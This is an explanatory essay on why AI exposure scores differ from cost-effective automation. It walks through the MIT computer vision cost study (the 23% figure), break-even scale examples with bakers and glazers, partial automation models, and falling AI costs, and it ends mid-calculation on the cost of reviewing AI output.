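# Technical feasibility and cost-effectiveness in estimates of AI automation

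## What separates work that AI could do from work worth automating?

Economists who study AI and employment usually start from what AI could do. They break jobs into tasks, judge whether an AI system could perform each task or substantially speed it up, and add up the results. This gives a measure of *exposure*, which doesn't account for what the AI would cost or whether anyone uses it. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) contains the most quoted estimate of this kind. It found that about 80% of US workers are in jobs where large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and about 19% are in jobs where they could affect at least half.

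Work that AI could do is worth automating for an employer only if automation is *cost-effective*, meaning that building, maintaining and running the system costs less in total than the labor it replaces. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much exposed work passes that test in computer vision (software that interprets images). They found that only 23% of the pay for exposed vision tasks went to tasks that firms acting on their own would gain from automating.

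### How an exposure score is made

Most exposure estimates begin with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks that make them up. Release 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. In a typical entry, gambling cage workers cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons.

Someone, or some model, then rates each task. Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. "Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. The authors admit that the 50% line is somewhat arbitrary. They picked it because raters could easily interpret it, and they set it high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the ratings. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who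 Counts as Exposed?*, an open index meant for regular re-estimation, keep the same definition and sort tasks into four classes:

- E0: no meaningful exposure (weight 0)
- E1: a general-purpose AI system can halve the time by itself (weight 1)
- E2: halving the time would take additional software or integration with the organization's systems (weight ½)
- E3: halving the time depends on the AI's ability to interpret images or video (weight ½)

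The raters in 2023 were GPT-4, the authors, and annotators with experience reviewing OpenAI's models. Mouchel and colleagues instead used seven downloadable models. In the main version of the index, they gave each model recent news and research passages about the task it was rating.

The last step is to weight the ratings up to the occupation. In the 2026 index the score of occupation $k$ is

$$\varepsilon_k=\sum_i \pi_{k,i}\,\beta_{k,i}$$

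where $\beta_{k,i}$ is the weight of task $i$ and $\pi_{k,i}$ is the estimated share of working time that the task takes up. A clerk who spends half the week on an E1 task, 30% on an E2 task and 20% on an E0 task would score 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. Eloundou and colleagues used a cruder weighting, in which tasks that O\*NET labels "core" count twice as much as "supplemental" ones. For a national figure, researchers combine the occupation scores with employment data, for instance by counting the workers in occupations that score above 0.5.

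Eloundou and colleagues gave E2 tasks half weight to allow for the extra investment in software that these tasks need. This is about as close as an exposure score comes to including a price, but the weight is the same whether the software would cost a thousand dollars or ten million. The choice of weight also has a large effect on the results. Mouchel and colleagues recomputed the 2023 scores and found 5.5 million US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 if E2 and E3 tasks get no credit, 36.2 million if they get half credit, and 74.1 million if they get full credit. They argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because that depends on how much unbuilt software should count as exposure today. A cost study of the same tasks would instead estimate what the software would cost and whether the savings would pay for it.

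### Capability, cost and use

Whether AI will take over a task involves three questions: whether AI can do the task, whether it would cost less than the worker, and whether firms in fact use it. Exposure scores concern the first question. On the second, *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), explains that in standard economic theory a firm compares the unit cost of labor and of machinery for each task and gives the task to the cheaper one. Svanberg and colleagues turn this into a two-part condition, in which a machine has the economic advantage in a task when the task is exposed and the machine costs less than the human.

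A task can be technically feasible for AI but not cost-effective to automate. Suppose a pottery employs four glazers at $50,000 a year each, and each spends 5% of the working week checking fired mugs for cracks. A camera and a trained model could find the cracks just as well, so the task is exposed. But the checking costs the pottery only $10,000 a year, or $50,000 over five years. The AI system would cost $60,000 to set up, $6,000 a year to maintain, and $250 a year to run for each glazer whose checking it takes over. That comes to $95,000 over five years, so the pottery would spend less by having the glazers keep checking the mugs. A factory with forty such workers would pay the same for set-up and maintenance. Its five-year bill would be $140,000, against $500,000 of labor.

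Somewhere between four workers and forty, the answer flips. Write $F$ for the costs that do not depend on the amount of work (here $90,000 over five years), $w$ for the labor cost of the task per worker ($12,500) and $r$ for the running cost per worker ($1,250). Ignoring interest, the system is cheaper once the number of workers $n$ satisfies

$$n>\frac{F}{w-r}=\frac{90{,}000}{11{,}250}=8$$

Svanberg and colleagues call this break-even point the *minimum viable scale*, the amount of work at which the AI system's average cost equals that of human labor. If anything, the calculation overstates the savings from AI. Four glazers spending 5% of their time each add up to a fifth of one person's hours, and the pottery saves its $10,000 only if it can cut those hours or put them to other use.

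Svanberg and colleagues divide the costs of a real system into engineering costs (building and maintaining it), costs that depend on how accurate it must be (data and the computing used in training), and running costs, which grow with the amount of work. Spending on accuracy behaves like a fixed cost, because the firm needs the same training data whether it checks a thousand mugs or a million. It can be very large, since it rises steeply with the required accuracy. Two members of the same team write in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* that general models do not remove this cost, because someone still has to pay to fit the model to a particular business.

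For some tasks a ready-made model is good enough as it is, and then the bill looks different. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) sets out the comparison for a task that takes a person one hour. AI is the cheaper method when

$$\frac{p\,k}{\gamma}+w\,v\le w$$

Here $w$ is the hourly wage, $k$ the computing the task requires (including failed attempts), $p$ the price of computing, $\gamma$ the efficiency of the AI, and $v$ the hours a person spends reviewing and correcting the result. If review takes 45 minutes, the computing has to cost less than 15 minutes of pay. Even a capable model can fail this test if its work needs a lot of checking. The inequality also assumes that the firm has already connected the AI to its systems. If it has not, the present value of the savings must also cover the cost of connecting it.

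A system can pass the cost test and still not be adopted. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, arrange existing measures in layers: what AI could do, what available tools make possible, what people use AI for, and what they hand over to it in a standing workflow. To study the last layer, they compared about 888,000 instruction files that people had written for AI agents with the task descriptions in O\*NET. Agent use fell off among the highest-paid and most educated occupations, and the availability of tools could not explain the drop. They conclude that technical feasibility is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of adoption. The people who publish such files are mostly technically sophisticated early adopters, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary firms, and none of the layers isolates price. People also use chatbots for parts of tasks that Mouchel and colleagues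 rate as unexposed (E0), because a tool can be useful without halving the time a task takes.

### Full and partial automation

The pottery had a choice between the glazers and the machine. It could also have let the machine flag suspicious mugs and had a glazer look at only those. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, include that option by writing the total cost of a task as

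$$C=\big[\delta(1-r)+(1-\delta)\big]L+\kappa$$

where $L$ is what the task would cost with labor alone, $\delta$ is the fraction of the task that AI could technically perform, $r$ is now the share of labor that the AI saves within that fraction, and $\kappa$ is the cost of the AI. Full automation means $r=1$, partial automation means $r$ somewhere between 0 and 1. A person may therefore still have work to do on a "fully" automated task. One of their examples is the gambling manager who walks the floor looking for cheats: cameras can pick up odd betting patterns and hand movements, but not whispering.

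Partial automation is often the cheapest option because labor savings rise roughly in proportion to the uncertainty the AI removes, while each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. Going from good to nearly perfect can cost far more than all the earlier gains combined. At some point, another gain costs more than the labor it saves, so a firm that minimizes costs stops there and keeps people for the remaining work. In radiology, for example, the AI might separate normal scans from abnormal ones and leave the diagnosis to the radiologist.

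Exposure scores do not clearly separate work that AI could do from work worth automating. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish uses of AI that help workers from uses that displace them. Svanberg and colleagues avoid this problem by modeling only systems good enough to replace the person at the task, but a task that fails their test might still be worth automating in part.

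### What the scores leave out, and what they are good for

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list several limits that apply to every exposure measure. The measures are not linked to wages, investment costs or prices. They don't measure how likely adoption is, though law, ethics and culture can all hold it back even where the economics are favorable. They depend on human or model assessments of what AI can do. There is also no agreed interpretation of a high score, which might mean that the occupation will disappear, that it will change, or that its workers need retraining.

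Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when adoption would happen either, yet researchers still use their 2023 ratings in analyses published in 2026. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call the ratings "signals, not forecasts" and think this would remain true of updated ratings. They cite a study by Yin and colleagues in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric and produced average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. This spread suggests that the scores depend a good deal on the choice of rater.

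Another criticism of exposure scores is that they describe tasks as people do them now, while a powerful technology may lead a firm to reorganize the whole process. Some tasks may then vanish without any machine taking them over, just as a pottery that switches to a glaze that doesn't crack no longer needs to check for cracks. This criticism is fair, but it does not favor cost studies over exposure scores, because Svanberg and colleagues and Li and colleagues also take the O\*NET tasks as given.

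The scores were designed to measure potential, which makes them useful in ways that records of adoption are not. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi argue in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) that recorded use shows what workers are doing with AI, while exposure shows what they could be doing. Where organizations are slow to adopt AI, use can badly understate what it is capable of. The scores also have some predictive value, since occupations rated as more exposed tend to show more AI use later. As for unemployment, Lund and colleagues cite work by Frank and colleagues, who found that single scores predict the risk poorly but that a weighted combination of five explains 29.8% of its variation across occupations. This correlation doesn't show how much of the link is due to firms replacing people with AI.

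### Why the gap matters for the pace of job loss

If firms automated half of all tasks within a few years, they would enormously disrupt the labor market, but if the change took decades, workers might adapt, as they did when employment moved from farms to factories. Svanberg and colleagues open with this contrast and object that exposure scores could be the same in both cases. Costs help distinguish the two. Firms can quickly automate work that is already cheaper to automate than to have people do, but they won't automate the rest until systems become cheaper or one system can serve many firms. Brookings describes two similar phases, an initial wave of disruption and then a slower spread. Policymakers need to know how large the initial wave is to decide how soon to pay for retraining.

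The consultancy McKinsey had tried to get from potential to pace a little earlier. The adoption scenarios in McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, from June 2023, allow for the time it takes to build a working product, the cost of the technology compared with human labor, and the time that technologies have historically needed to spread. In these scenarios adoption comes later in China, India and Mexico than in richer countries, because lower wages leave less to save. A month later Ellingrud, Sanghvi and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and the future of work in America*, applied the approach to the United States and reported that automation could take over 29.5% of hours worked by 2030. A footnote explains that this is the midpoint of a range from 3.7% to 55.3%. (The 57% of US work hours in McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us*, from November 2025, is a different kind of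 number, an estimate of technical potential.)

Svanberg and colleagues round the range to 4% to 55%. They knew of no other attempt to go beyond exposure, but doubted that anyone could draw conclusions from such an imprecise forecast. The width may well be justified, given how much was uncertain in 2023, but the range combines uncertainty about technical progress, cost and the speed of adoption, so a reader cannot tell how much of it comes from cost. Svanberg and colleagues isolated the cost question, and chose computer vision because researchers already knew more about what those systems cost to build.

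## How did the MIT study decide which vision tasks were worth automating?

For each vision task (one that a computer vision system could perform, such as inspecting products for defects), Svanberg and colleagues compared the five-year cost of labor with that of an AI system in firms of different sizes. The 23% is a share of *vision-task pay*, the part of workers' wages and benefits that goes to vision tasks.

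### Choosing the tasks

The team selected vision tasks by hand from O\*NET because they could not use a list from earlier exposure research. One existing data set, for instance, gave "Analyze market conditions or trends" high scores for image-based machine learning. O\*NET links most tasks to one or more generic "work activities", such as "Inspect items for damage or defects". The team picked out 190 activities that computer vision might take over, reviewed the 1,922 pairs of a task and one of these activities, and kept 420, of which 414 exist in US non-farm businesses. Each pair counts as a separate vision task. For "Diagnose fractures using X-rays", the team counted analyzing the image but not making the diagnosis, because they assumed that a clinician would still make the official diagnosis.

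The researchers' exclusions affect the denominator of the 23%. They left out driving and flying, which need much more than a vision system. They also left out reading gauges, because it's cheaper to have the gauge send readings digitally, and spotting contraband during a cell search, because the guard has to search the cell anyway. So the researchers made some economic judgments before they compared costs.

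### How accurate the system must be

Svanberg and colleagues used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit people familiar with each occupation and asked them for the highest error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified. Earlier studies had asked AI experts about jobs they didn't know. The team collected an average of nine answers per task. For 33 tasks they found nobody who knew the work, so they used the average required accuracy of the other tasks, 92%. They acknowledge that respondents may have had only a vague idea of tolerable error rates, or may have counted mistakes from other parts of the job.

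Survey respondents also reported whether images of the work and records of its outcome already existed and, if not, how expensive they would be to collect. The researchers converted the answers into dollars using their own scale, from half a cent for "very cheap" to $15.63 for "very expensive". Each data point needs both an image and an outcome, so it could cost up to $31.25.

To get from accuracy to the amount of data, they used a formula from Thompson, Fleming and colleagues (2024), in *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems*. For an existing model that a firm adapts to its own task by further training (*fine-tuning*), the formula is

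$$\log_{10}(\text{error})=-0.813-0.123\log_{10}(N)+0.609\,c+0.622\,s$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $c$ is the complexity of the task, on a scale where 1 means telling apart 1,000 equally common kinds of image. The last variable, $s$, is 1 if the system must mark out objects within the image and 0 if it only has to classify the image. Pilot surveys failed to produce usable answers about complexity, so the team estimated the number of categories for each task themselves.

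Because the coefficient on $N$ is small, halving the error takes $2^{1/0.123}$, or about 280, times as much data. For a task with two equally common answers, such as cracked or not cracked, the formula gives about 100 labeled images for 90% accuracy, 29,000 for 95% and 8.1 million for 97.5%. If each labeled image costs $1, the cost of the data rises from about $100 to $8.1 million, which is more than most firms would ever spend on checking for cracks.

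### The two bills

The five-year cost of the AI system is

$$C_{\text{AI}}=B+D+T+\sum_{t=0}^{4}\left[\frac{M+KD}{(1+d)^t}+\frac{R+KT}{\big((1+d)(1+m)\big)^t}\right]$$

The firm pays upfront for building the system ($B$), data ($D$) and training compute ($T$). Every year it pays maintenance ($M$) and running costs ($R$), and it retrains the system $K$ times because accuracy falls as the world changes. In the main estimate, $K$ is 1, and each retraining needs about as much data as the original training. The discount rate $d$ is 5%, and $m$ reflects an assumed 22% annual fall in the cost of computing.

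Data and engineering account for most of the cost of automating a vision task in the study. Svanberg and colleagues put engineering at $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, whatever the task. Computing adds little to the total. At the study's prices, training on a million images costs a little over a dollar, and running the system costs about $800 a year for each full-time worker's worth of hours.

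The labor bill is

$$C_{\text{labor}}=\sum_{t=0}^{4}\frac{1.449\,w\,v\,n}{(1+d)^t}$$

where $w$ is the annual wage, $v$ the task's share of the worker's duties, and $n$ the number of workers in the firm who do it. The factor 1.449 adds benefits to wages. No data set records $v$ directly, so the team used O\*NET's ratings of how important each task is to the job. If a task gets 6% of an occupation's total importance score, it gets 6% of the pay.

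The researchers also had to estimate $n$, because public statistics don't show how many bakers or inspectors each firm employs. They assumed that a single-site firm has ten occupations of equal size, and that the number of occupations rises slowly as a firm adds sites. The equal-size assumption is crude, since a bakery surely has more bakers than accountants.

### How many bakers would justify a system?

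The paper gives the example of a small bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each. Checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6% of their duties, so automating the checks would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year, far less than the system would cost. Stackpole's summary for MIT's business school, *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*, describes the 6% as a share of the bakers' time, although the model derives such percentages from the importance ratings.

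The same inputs show how large the bakery would have to be. Five annual payments of $1, starting now and discounted at 5%, are worth $4.546 today. Engineering alone therefore costs

$$1{,}765{,}000+4.546\times242{,}840\approx 2.87\text{ million dollars}$$

and the labor cost saved per baker, with benefits, is

$$4.546\times1.449\times0.06\times48{,}000\approx 19{,}000\text{ dollars}$$

Dividing one by the other gives a break-even point of about 150 bakers. The cost of data would raise this number, while running costs would add only a baker or two. Brookings describes the $48,000 as compensation, which would mean it already includes benefits. In that case the bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even.

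Svanberg and colleagues also considered a "bare-bones" system, for cases where an existing model is nearly good enough and the firm already has the data. They assumed that data and computing would be free and that two part-time engineers would build the system for $165,000 and maintain it for $122,840 a year. This lowers the five-year cost to about $720,000 and the break-even point to about 38 bakers, still far more than a neighborhood bakery employs.

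### What the comparison showed

About 36% of jobs in US non-farm businesses include at least one vision task, but only 8% include one that the employer would save money by automating. The shares of pay are much smaller because vision tasks make up only 2% to 30% of any occupation that has them. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all compensation, and those worth automating account for 0.4%. The 23% is the ratio of these two figures before rounding, so it is a share of the pay for vision tasks, not of all work.

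Most of that 23% comes from very large employers. The median employee works in a firm with 500 to 749 people, where almost none of the vision work is worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. A firm as large as Walmart, with 1.6 million US employees, could profitably automate about 85%.

Firm size also helps explain why costs must fall exponentially for the share worth automating to rise linearly. The labor cost that a single system could replace ranges from under $1,000 in some firms to over $100 million in others. The number of firms above a given size roughly halves each time that size doubles, a pattern known as Zipf's law, so firms with 1,000 to 2,000 employees have about as many workers in total as firms with 10,000 to 20,000. Each time the cost of a system halves, firms half as large can afford it, which adds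 a similar amount of pay to the total worth automating. Cutting the cost from $2 million to $1 million therefore adds about as much as cutting it from $200,000 to $100,000.

### How far the 23% moves

Svanberg and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time. They tested engineering costs 80% lower and twice as high, data prices half and twice as high, and system lifetimes of two and ten years. They also changed the required accuracy, the complexity of the tasks, the price of computing and the frequency of retraining. Accuracy, data and engineering mattered most, but no single change raised the share worth automating above 33%, because the other costs remained.

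The researchers also varied the benefits of automation. Their main estimate assumes that a system is worth as much as the worker it replaces, but it could be worth more if, for example, a factory finds it easier to run a machine for an extra shift than to hire someone. If the system delivered twice the worker's value, the share of vision-task pay worth automating would rise to 30%. The bare-bones costs, which assume free data, free computing and a tiny engineering team, had the largest effect. They raised the share to 49%, so about half of vision-task pay would still not be worth automating firm by firm.

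These tests support the broad conclusion, that much exposed vision work was not worth automating for individual firms, more strongly than the exact figure of 23%. They cover changes in prices and benefits, but some of the study's other assumptions are harder to check.

### Where the estimate is weakest

The engineering costs come from a single non-vision project, a demand-forecasting system that IBM built for a client. Six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each accounted for $1.44 million, most of the cost of building it. At the rate for the client's own engineers, $16,666 a month, the same team would have cost $925,000 in total, and the bakery would break even at about 107 bakers. Li and colleagues took their cost inputs from this study, so their lower estimate of about 11% is not an independent check on those costs.

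The accuracy formula also has little data behind it. Thompson and colleagues fitted it to 48 published results and eight projects by IBM clients, then tested it on six more projects. None of the data they fitted it to had an accuracy above 95%, but about 40% of the vision tasks need more than that, so Svanberg and colleagues had to extrapolate. The curve is so steep that a small error in predicted accuracy can mean a very large error in the amount of data needed. In one test project, the medical device maker Boston Scientific reached a 1% error rate with 61,000 images. The formula predicted a 4% error rate for that project, and reaching 1% would take about 5 billion images according to the formula. In another test project, the formula predicted a 1% error rate for a system that got 45% wrong.

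If the formula generally overstates the data needed for high accuracy, the true share is above 23%. It could exceed 49% only if engineering cost less than in the bare-bones case, which already assumes free data. Svanberg and colleagues tried two other published scaling curves and reported no substantial change, but they warn in their discussion of limitations that the choice of curve can have a larger effect.

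The estimate also depends on whether a firm can separate a vision task from the rest of the job. A baker may notice spoiled fruit while chopping it, so a camera would save no time. The study assumes that each task can be split off and that the machine can take over all of it. Where this is wrong, 23% is too high. The figure could also be too low, because one system might serve several tasks that O\*NET lists separately, such as when a doctor and a nurse read the same X-ray. The study mentions both possibilities but does not estimate how much either would change the result.

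The estimate also depends on the technology of its time. The training costs assume a model the size of VGG-19, an image model from 2014, and a firm that started with a better model might need less data. In an interview published as MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor–For Now* (2024), co-author Neil Thompson expected the study's model to remain a useful guide in the coming years because AI improves predictably. That is a reason to trust the method for longer than the estimate, because system costs change even when AI improves predictably.

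### The comparison with unemployment records

Svanberg and colleagues also checked whether their measures could account for past unemployment. They extended the analysis in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023), which used state records from 2010 to 2020 to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupational group were to be receiving unemployment benefits. Svanberg's team used the share of pay that goes to vision tasks and a score for how close those tasks are to being worth automating. Together, these two measures explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk. The best of the earlier scores explained 10.7%, and most explained less than 3%.

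This result doesn't show how much the cost estimates add, because the regression included both exposure and cost. To isolate the value of adding cost, the team would have had to run the regression with exposure alone and then see how much the $R^2$ rose when they added the cost score. They report no such comparison, so exposure to computer vision might explain nearly all of the 10.9% by itself.

The regression is also a limited test because the cost score reflects prices from around 2022, while the unemployment happened between 2010 and 2020. The team also did not control for education, skills, season or state. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025), the journal version of the original analysis, found that such factors explain 57.4% of the variation without any exposure scores. The vision measures may be higher in occupations where workers lose their jobs more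 often for other reasons.

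## What would make more of the work worth automating?

The 23% figure applies to firms that each build their own system at prices from around 2022 and automate each task either fully or not at all. More of the work could become worth automating if firms shared systems or automated only part of a task, if systems became cheaper, or if a general-purpose model could do the job without custom training.

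### Sharing one system

Selling one system to many firms (*AI-as-a-service*) had the largest effect of all the changes that Svanberg and colleagues tried. If a single system did every instance of a task in the US economy, tasks that account for 88% of vision-task pay would be worth automating. Most of that increase already comes once a system serves a whole industry group, such as bakeries and tortilla makers.

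In the bakery example, engineering costs about $2.87 million over five years, and checking ingredients costs a five-baker bakery about $95,000 in labor over the same period, so about thirty such bakeries could cover the engineering. But a provider would have to sign them up and install the system at each one. Svanberg and colleagues leave out those sales and installation costs, counting a shared task as worth automating when the combined pay for it exceeds the cost of developing and running one system. If the omitted costs came to $50,000 per bakery, the provider would need 64 customers, and if they came to $95,000 or more, no number of customers would be enough.

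The team doubts that providers will reach this scale soon. Companies resist change, workers may resist too, and sellers of business software can close as few as 20% of their deals. A system may also not work equally well for every customer. O\*NET counts reading X-rays and reading ultrasounds as one task, but a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may be bad at finding cancer in ultrasounds. Data may also be hard to get, because the firms that do the work are best placed to collect the images and may have good reasons to keep those images private.

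Brookings adds that the 88% figure holds only if providers charge competitive prices. High fixed costs tend to leave a market with few providers, perhaps only one, and a monopolist could charge so much that some firms would keep their workers on the task.

Svanberg and colleagues also simulated a gradual version, in which the scale available to each firm grows by a fixed percentage every year. Firms could automate a lot of vision work within a decade at 20% growth, but it would take decades at 5%. The five-baker bakery, which needs thirty times its own scale, would wait about 19 years at 20% and 70 years at 5%. These growth rates are assumptions, and they expect much of the spread of computer vision to come from cheaper systems instead.

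### Cheaper systems

Another set of simulations assumes that the whole cost of a system falls by 10%, 20% or 50% a year from 2022. The share worth automating passes half by 2026 only if costs fall by 50% a year, and even then people would still be cheaper for some vision tasks in 2042. At 10% a year, the share is still below half in 2042. Costs that fall by 20% a year take about three times as long to reach any given level as costs that halve every year, so at that rate the share would pass half by about 2034.

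The price of using AI models has fallen much faster than any of these paths. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold, or 92%, a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is first reached, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary a lot with the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, though even the lowest is faster than halving each year.

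A decline this fast would put computer vision ahead of the 50% path only if the total cost fell as quickly. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of having a model answer questions, and the nearest equivalent in the vision study is the cost of computing. That cost is tiny compared with engineering and data, and Brookings points out that whichever cost falls most slowly becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a system costs $1 million, of which $100,000 is for model use. If model use gets 13 times cheaper every year and everything else gets 5% cheaper, the total falls by 14% in the first year and by about 6% in the second. After that it falls by 5% a year, because almost none of the remaining cost is for model use.

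Better and cheaper models could plausibly bring down the other costs too. A model that writes code can do some of the engineers' work, and a better starting model may need less training data. Svanberg and colleagues expected these improvements, as well as better developer tools and more people who know how to use them, but thought they would be less predictable than the fall in computing costs. A firm would still have to install cameras, connect the system to its production line and check that it works, and a lower price per question wouldn't reduce those costs.

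### How much work would go each year?

If system costs halved every year, and firms automated each task in the year it became worthwhile, they would automate tasks accounting for 6% to 8% of vision-task pay a year at the peak. Svanberg and colleagues compare this with the 11% of US private-sector jobs that disappeared each year between 2017 and 2019. They conclude that the effects of AI automation should be smaller than existing job destruction.

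The 8% is a share of pay for vision tasks, while the 11% is a share of all private-sector jobs. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all pay, so the simulated losses are only about 0.13% of all pay, far smaller than they look in the comparison. But that is mostly because computer vision is a small part of AI, so it offers little reassurance about AI as a whole. The first figure also measures automated tasks, while the second measures lost jobs, and a bakery that automates 6% of its bakers' duties has not eliminated a baker. The job figure leaves out new jobs, which more than made up for the losses in those years.

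The peak also excludes the 23% that was already worth automating. The team expected a significant shock to the labor market as firms caught up on automating this work.

### Automating part of a task

To put numbers on partial automation, Li and colleagues had to estimate what each level of accuracy costs and how much labor it saves. For the cost, they fine-tuned an image model in 80 settings, with 2 to 500 categories of image and different amounts of data and sizes of model. They measured errors by *cross-entropy loss*, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. The fitted curve has the form

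$$H_{\text{AI}}=e^{k}\left(\frac{\alpha}{D^{a}}+\frac{\beta}{T^{b}}+\frac{\sigma}{M^{c}}+G\right)$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data, $T$ the number of training steps, $M$ the size of the model, and the other letters are constants that depend on the number of categories. Each further increase in data, training or size reduces the loss by less than the one before.

They then convert the loss into labor saved:

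$$r=\frac{H_{\text{task}}-H_{\text{AI}}}{H_{\text{task}}-H_{\text{req}}}$$

Here $H_{\text{task}}$ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, $H_{\text{AI}}$ is what remains after the AI has analyzed it, and $H_{\text{req}}$ is what remains when a worker does the task to the usual standard. For a mug that is equally likely to be cracked or sound, the uncertainty starts at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If a glazer normally reduces it to 0.09 and the AI reduces it to 0.24, the AI removes 0.45 of the 0.60 that the glazer would remove, so by the formula it saves 75% of the glazer's time.

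In one comparison, a small system saves 80% of the labor on a two-category task but only 35% on a 500-category task. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large saves 91% on the first task and 75% on the second. For the simpler task, the small system already achieves most of the savings, and further savings are expensive.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that working time is proportional to the remaining uncertainty. Li and colleagues support this with psychology experiments in which people took longer to react when they had more possibilities to choose between. But a glazer who inspects a mug must still pick it up and turn it around, however much the AI has narrowed down the answer. The formula also leaves out the time spent checking the AI's work. It probably overstates the savings wherever a person still has to see every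 case.

With these inputs, firms acting on their own would automate 10.8% of visual work, measured by pay: 2.4% through full and 8.4% through partial automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are tiny.

The two studies count different things, so the 10.8% is not a corrected version of the 23%. Suppose a task costs a firm $100,000 in pay, 60% of the work is visual, and an AI system would save 90% of that part. Svanberg and colleagues would count either the whole $100,000 or nothing, depending on whether it pays to replace the worker. Li and colleagues would count $54,000 out of $60,000. They also used a different accuracy curve and newer wage data, and asked workers for the typical error rate on a task instead of the highest tolerable one. So the gap between the two figures doesn't show the effect of allowing partial automation.

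In Li and colleagues' results, when one system serves the whole economy, firms automate 99.6% of visual work, measured by pay, with 95.8% automated fully and less than 4% partially. The provider pays for extra accuracy once, while the savings grow with the number of workers, so at a large enough scale it's worth paying for nearly all the accuracy a task needs. Cheaper data and training would also make more accuracy worth paying for. Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is often the long-run outcome and not just a stage on the way to full automation, but their results support this only when each firm builds its own system.

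Sharing within an industry group is enough to bring the total to 96.7%. At that scale, systems that automate only part of the visual work still do 93.4% of it on average.

The argument holds up better for complicated tasks that few people do. Zoologists have to tell apart hundreds of species, and in the model, even systems shared across an industry group automate less than half of the time they spend on vision tasks, and none of it fully. Airport security screeners mostly sort images into a handful of categories, and nearly all of their time on vision tasks is fully automated in the model.

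### Models that need no custom training

A general-purpose model that worked well enough without customization would remove most of the cost of data and perhaps much of the cost of engineering. Svanberg and colleagues thought this unlikely to happen for all vision tasks. Many visual tasks take place where there is no camera, or produce images that firms won't share, so the companies that build general models can't train on them. One of their case studies was a maker of industrial parts that wanted to identify which part to ship from customers' photos of broken ones. No outside provider was likely to have enough pictures to label every part in the firm's catalog. They also expected progress in general vision models to slow, because each small improvement would require a much larger training budget.

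The argument about data is the stronger of the two, but a provider doesn't need to have trained its model on a firm's parts if the model can compare a customer's photo with catalog pictures that the firm supplies along with it. Whether this works well enough will depend on the task, and a firm could find out by running a ready-made model and a fine-tuned one on the same photos. The prediction of slower progress has not held up well for language models, which have kept improving while the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen sharply.

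Svanberg and colleagues already expected language to differ from vision, because language models carry over more easily from one context to another and firms often have plenty of text on hand, such as emails and customer support chats. They still thought that many uses would need fine-tuning for specialized knowledge, such as the details of a firm's products.

The November 2026 article *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (Thompson and Saccocio, 2026) distinguishes more clearly between general-purpose language models and custom vision systems. A firm can start using a language model for far less than a custom vision system costs, so the fixed-cost barrier is lower. Reviewing and correcting the output remains expensive. The best models produced work that was usable without changes about two-thirds of the time, and getting from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often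 the most expensive step.

The two-thirds figure comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT FutureTech, the research group that Thompson directs. The study tested 41 language models on examples of 6,648 text-based tasks from O\*NET. People with experience of the work graded each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept it without edits. Across all models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' share of minimally sufficient answers rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The success rate was only 6 or 7 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long.

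If progress continued at that pace, the success rate for most of these tasks would reach 88% to 97% by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. High reliability was also much harder to reach than a passing average. They estimate that the best models of the period could succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

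These figures measure capability, not cost. The researchers put all the information a model needed into the prompt, whereas a firm would have to find that information and connect it to the system. They also included only tasks for which GPT-4 had predicted a time saving of at least 10%. In an interview with Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

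A simple calculation shows how much review matters. Let $s$ be the share of answers that are usable as they stand, and $v$ the time it takes to check an answer, as a fraction of the time the task takes by hand. If a person checks every answer and redoes the bad ones from scratch, the labor per task is $v+(1-s)$, so the AI saves time only if

$$v<s$$

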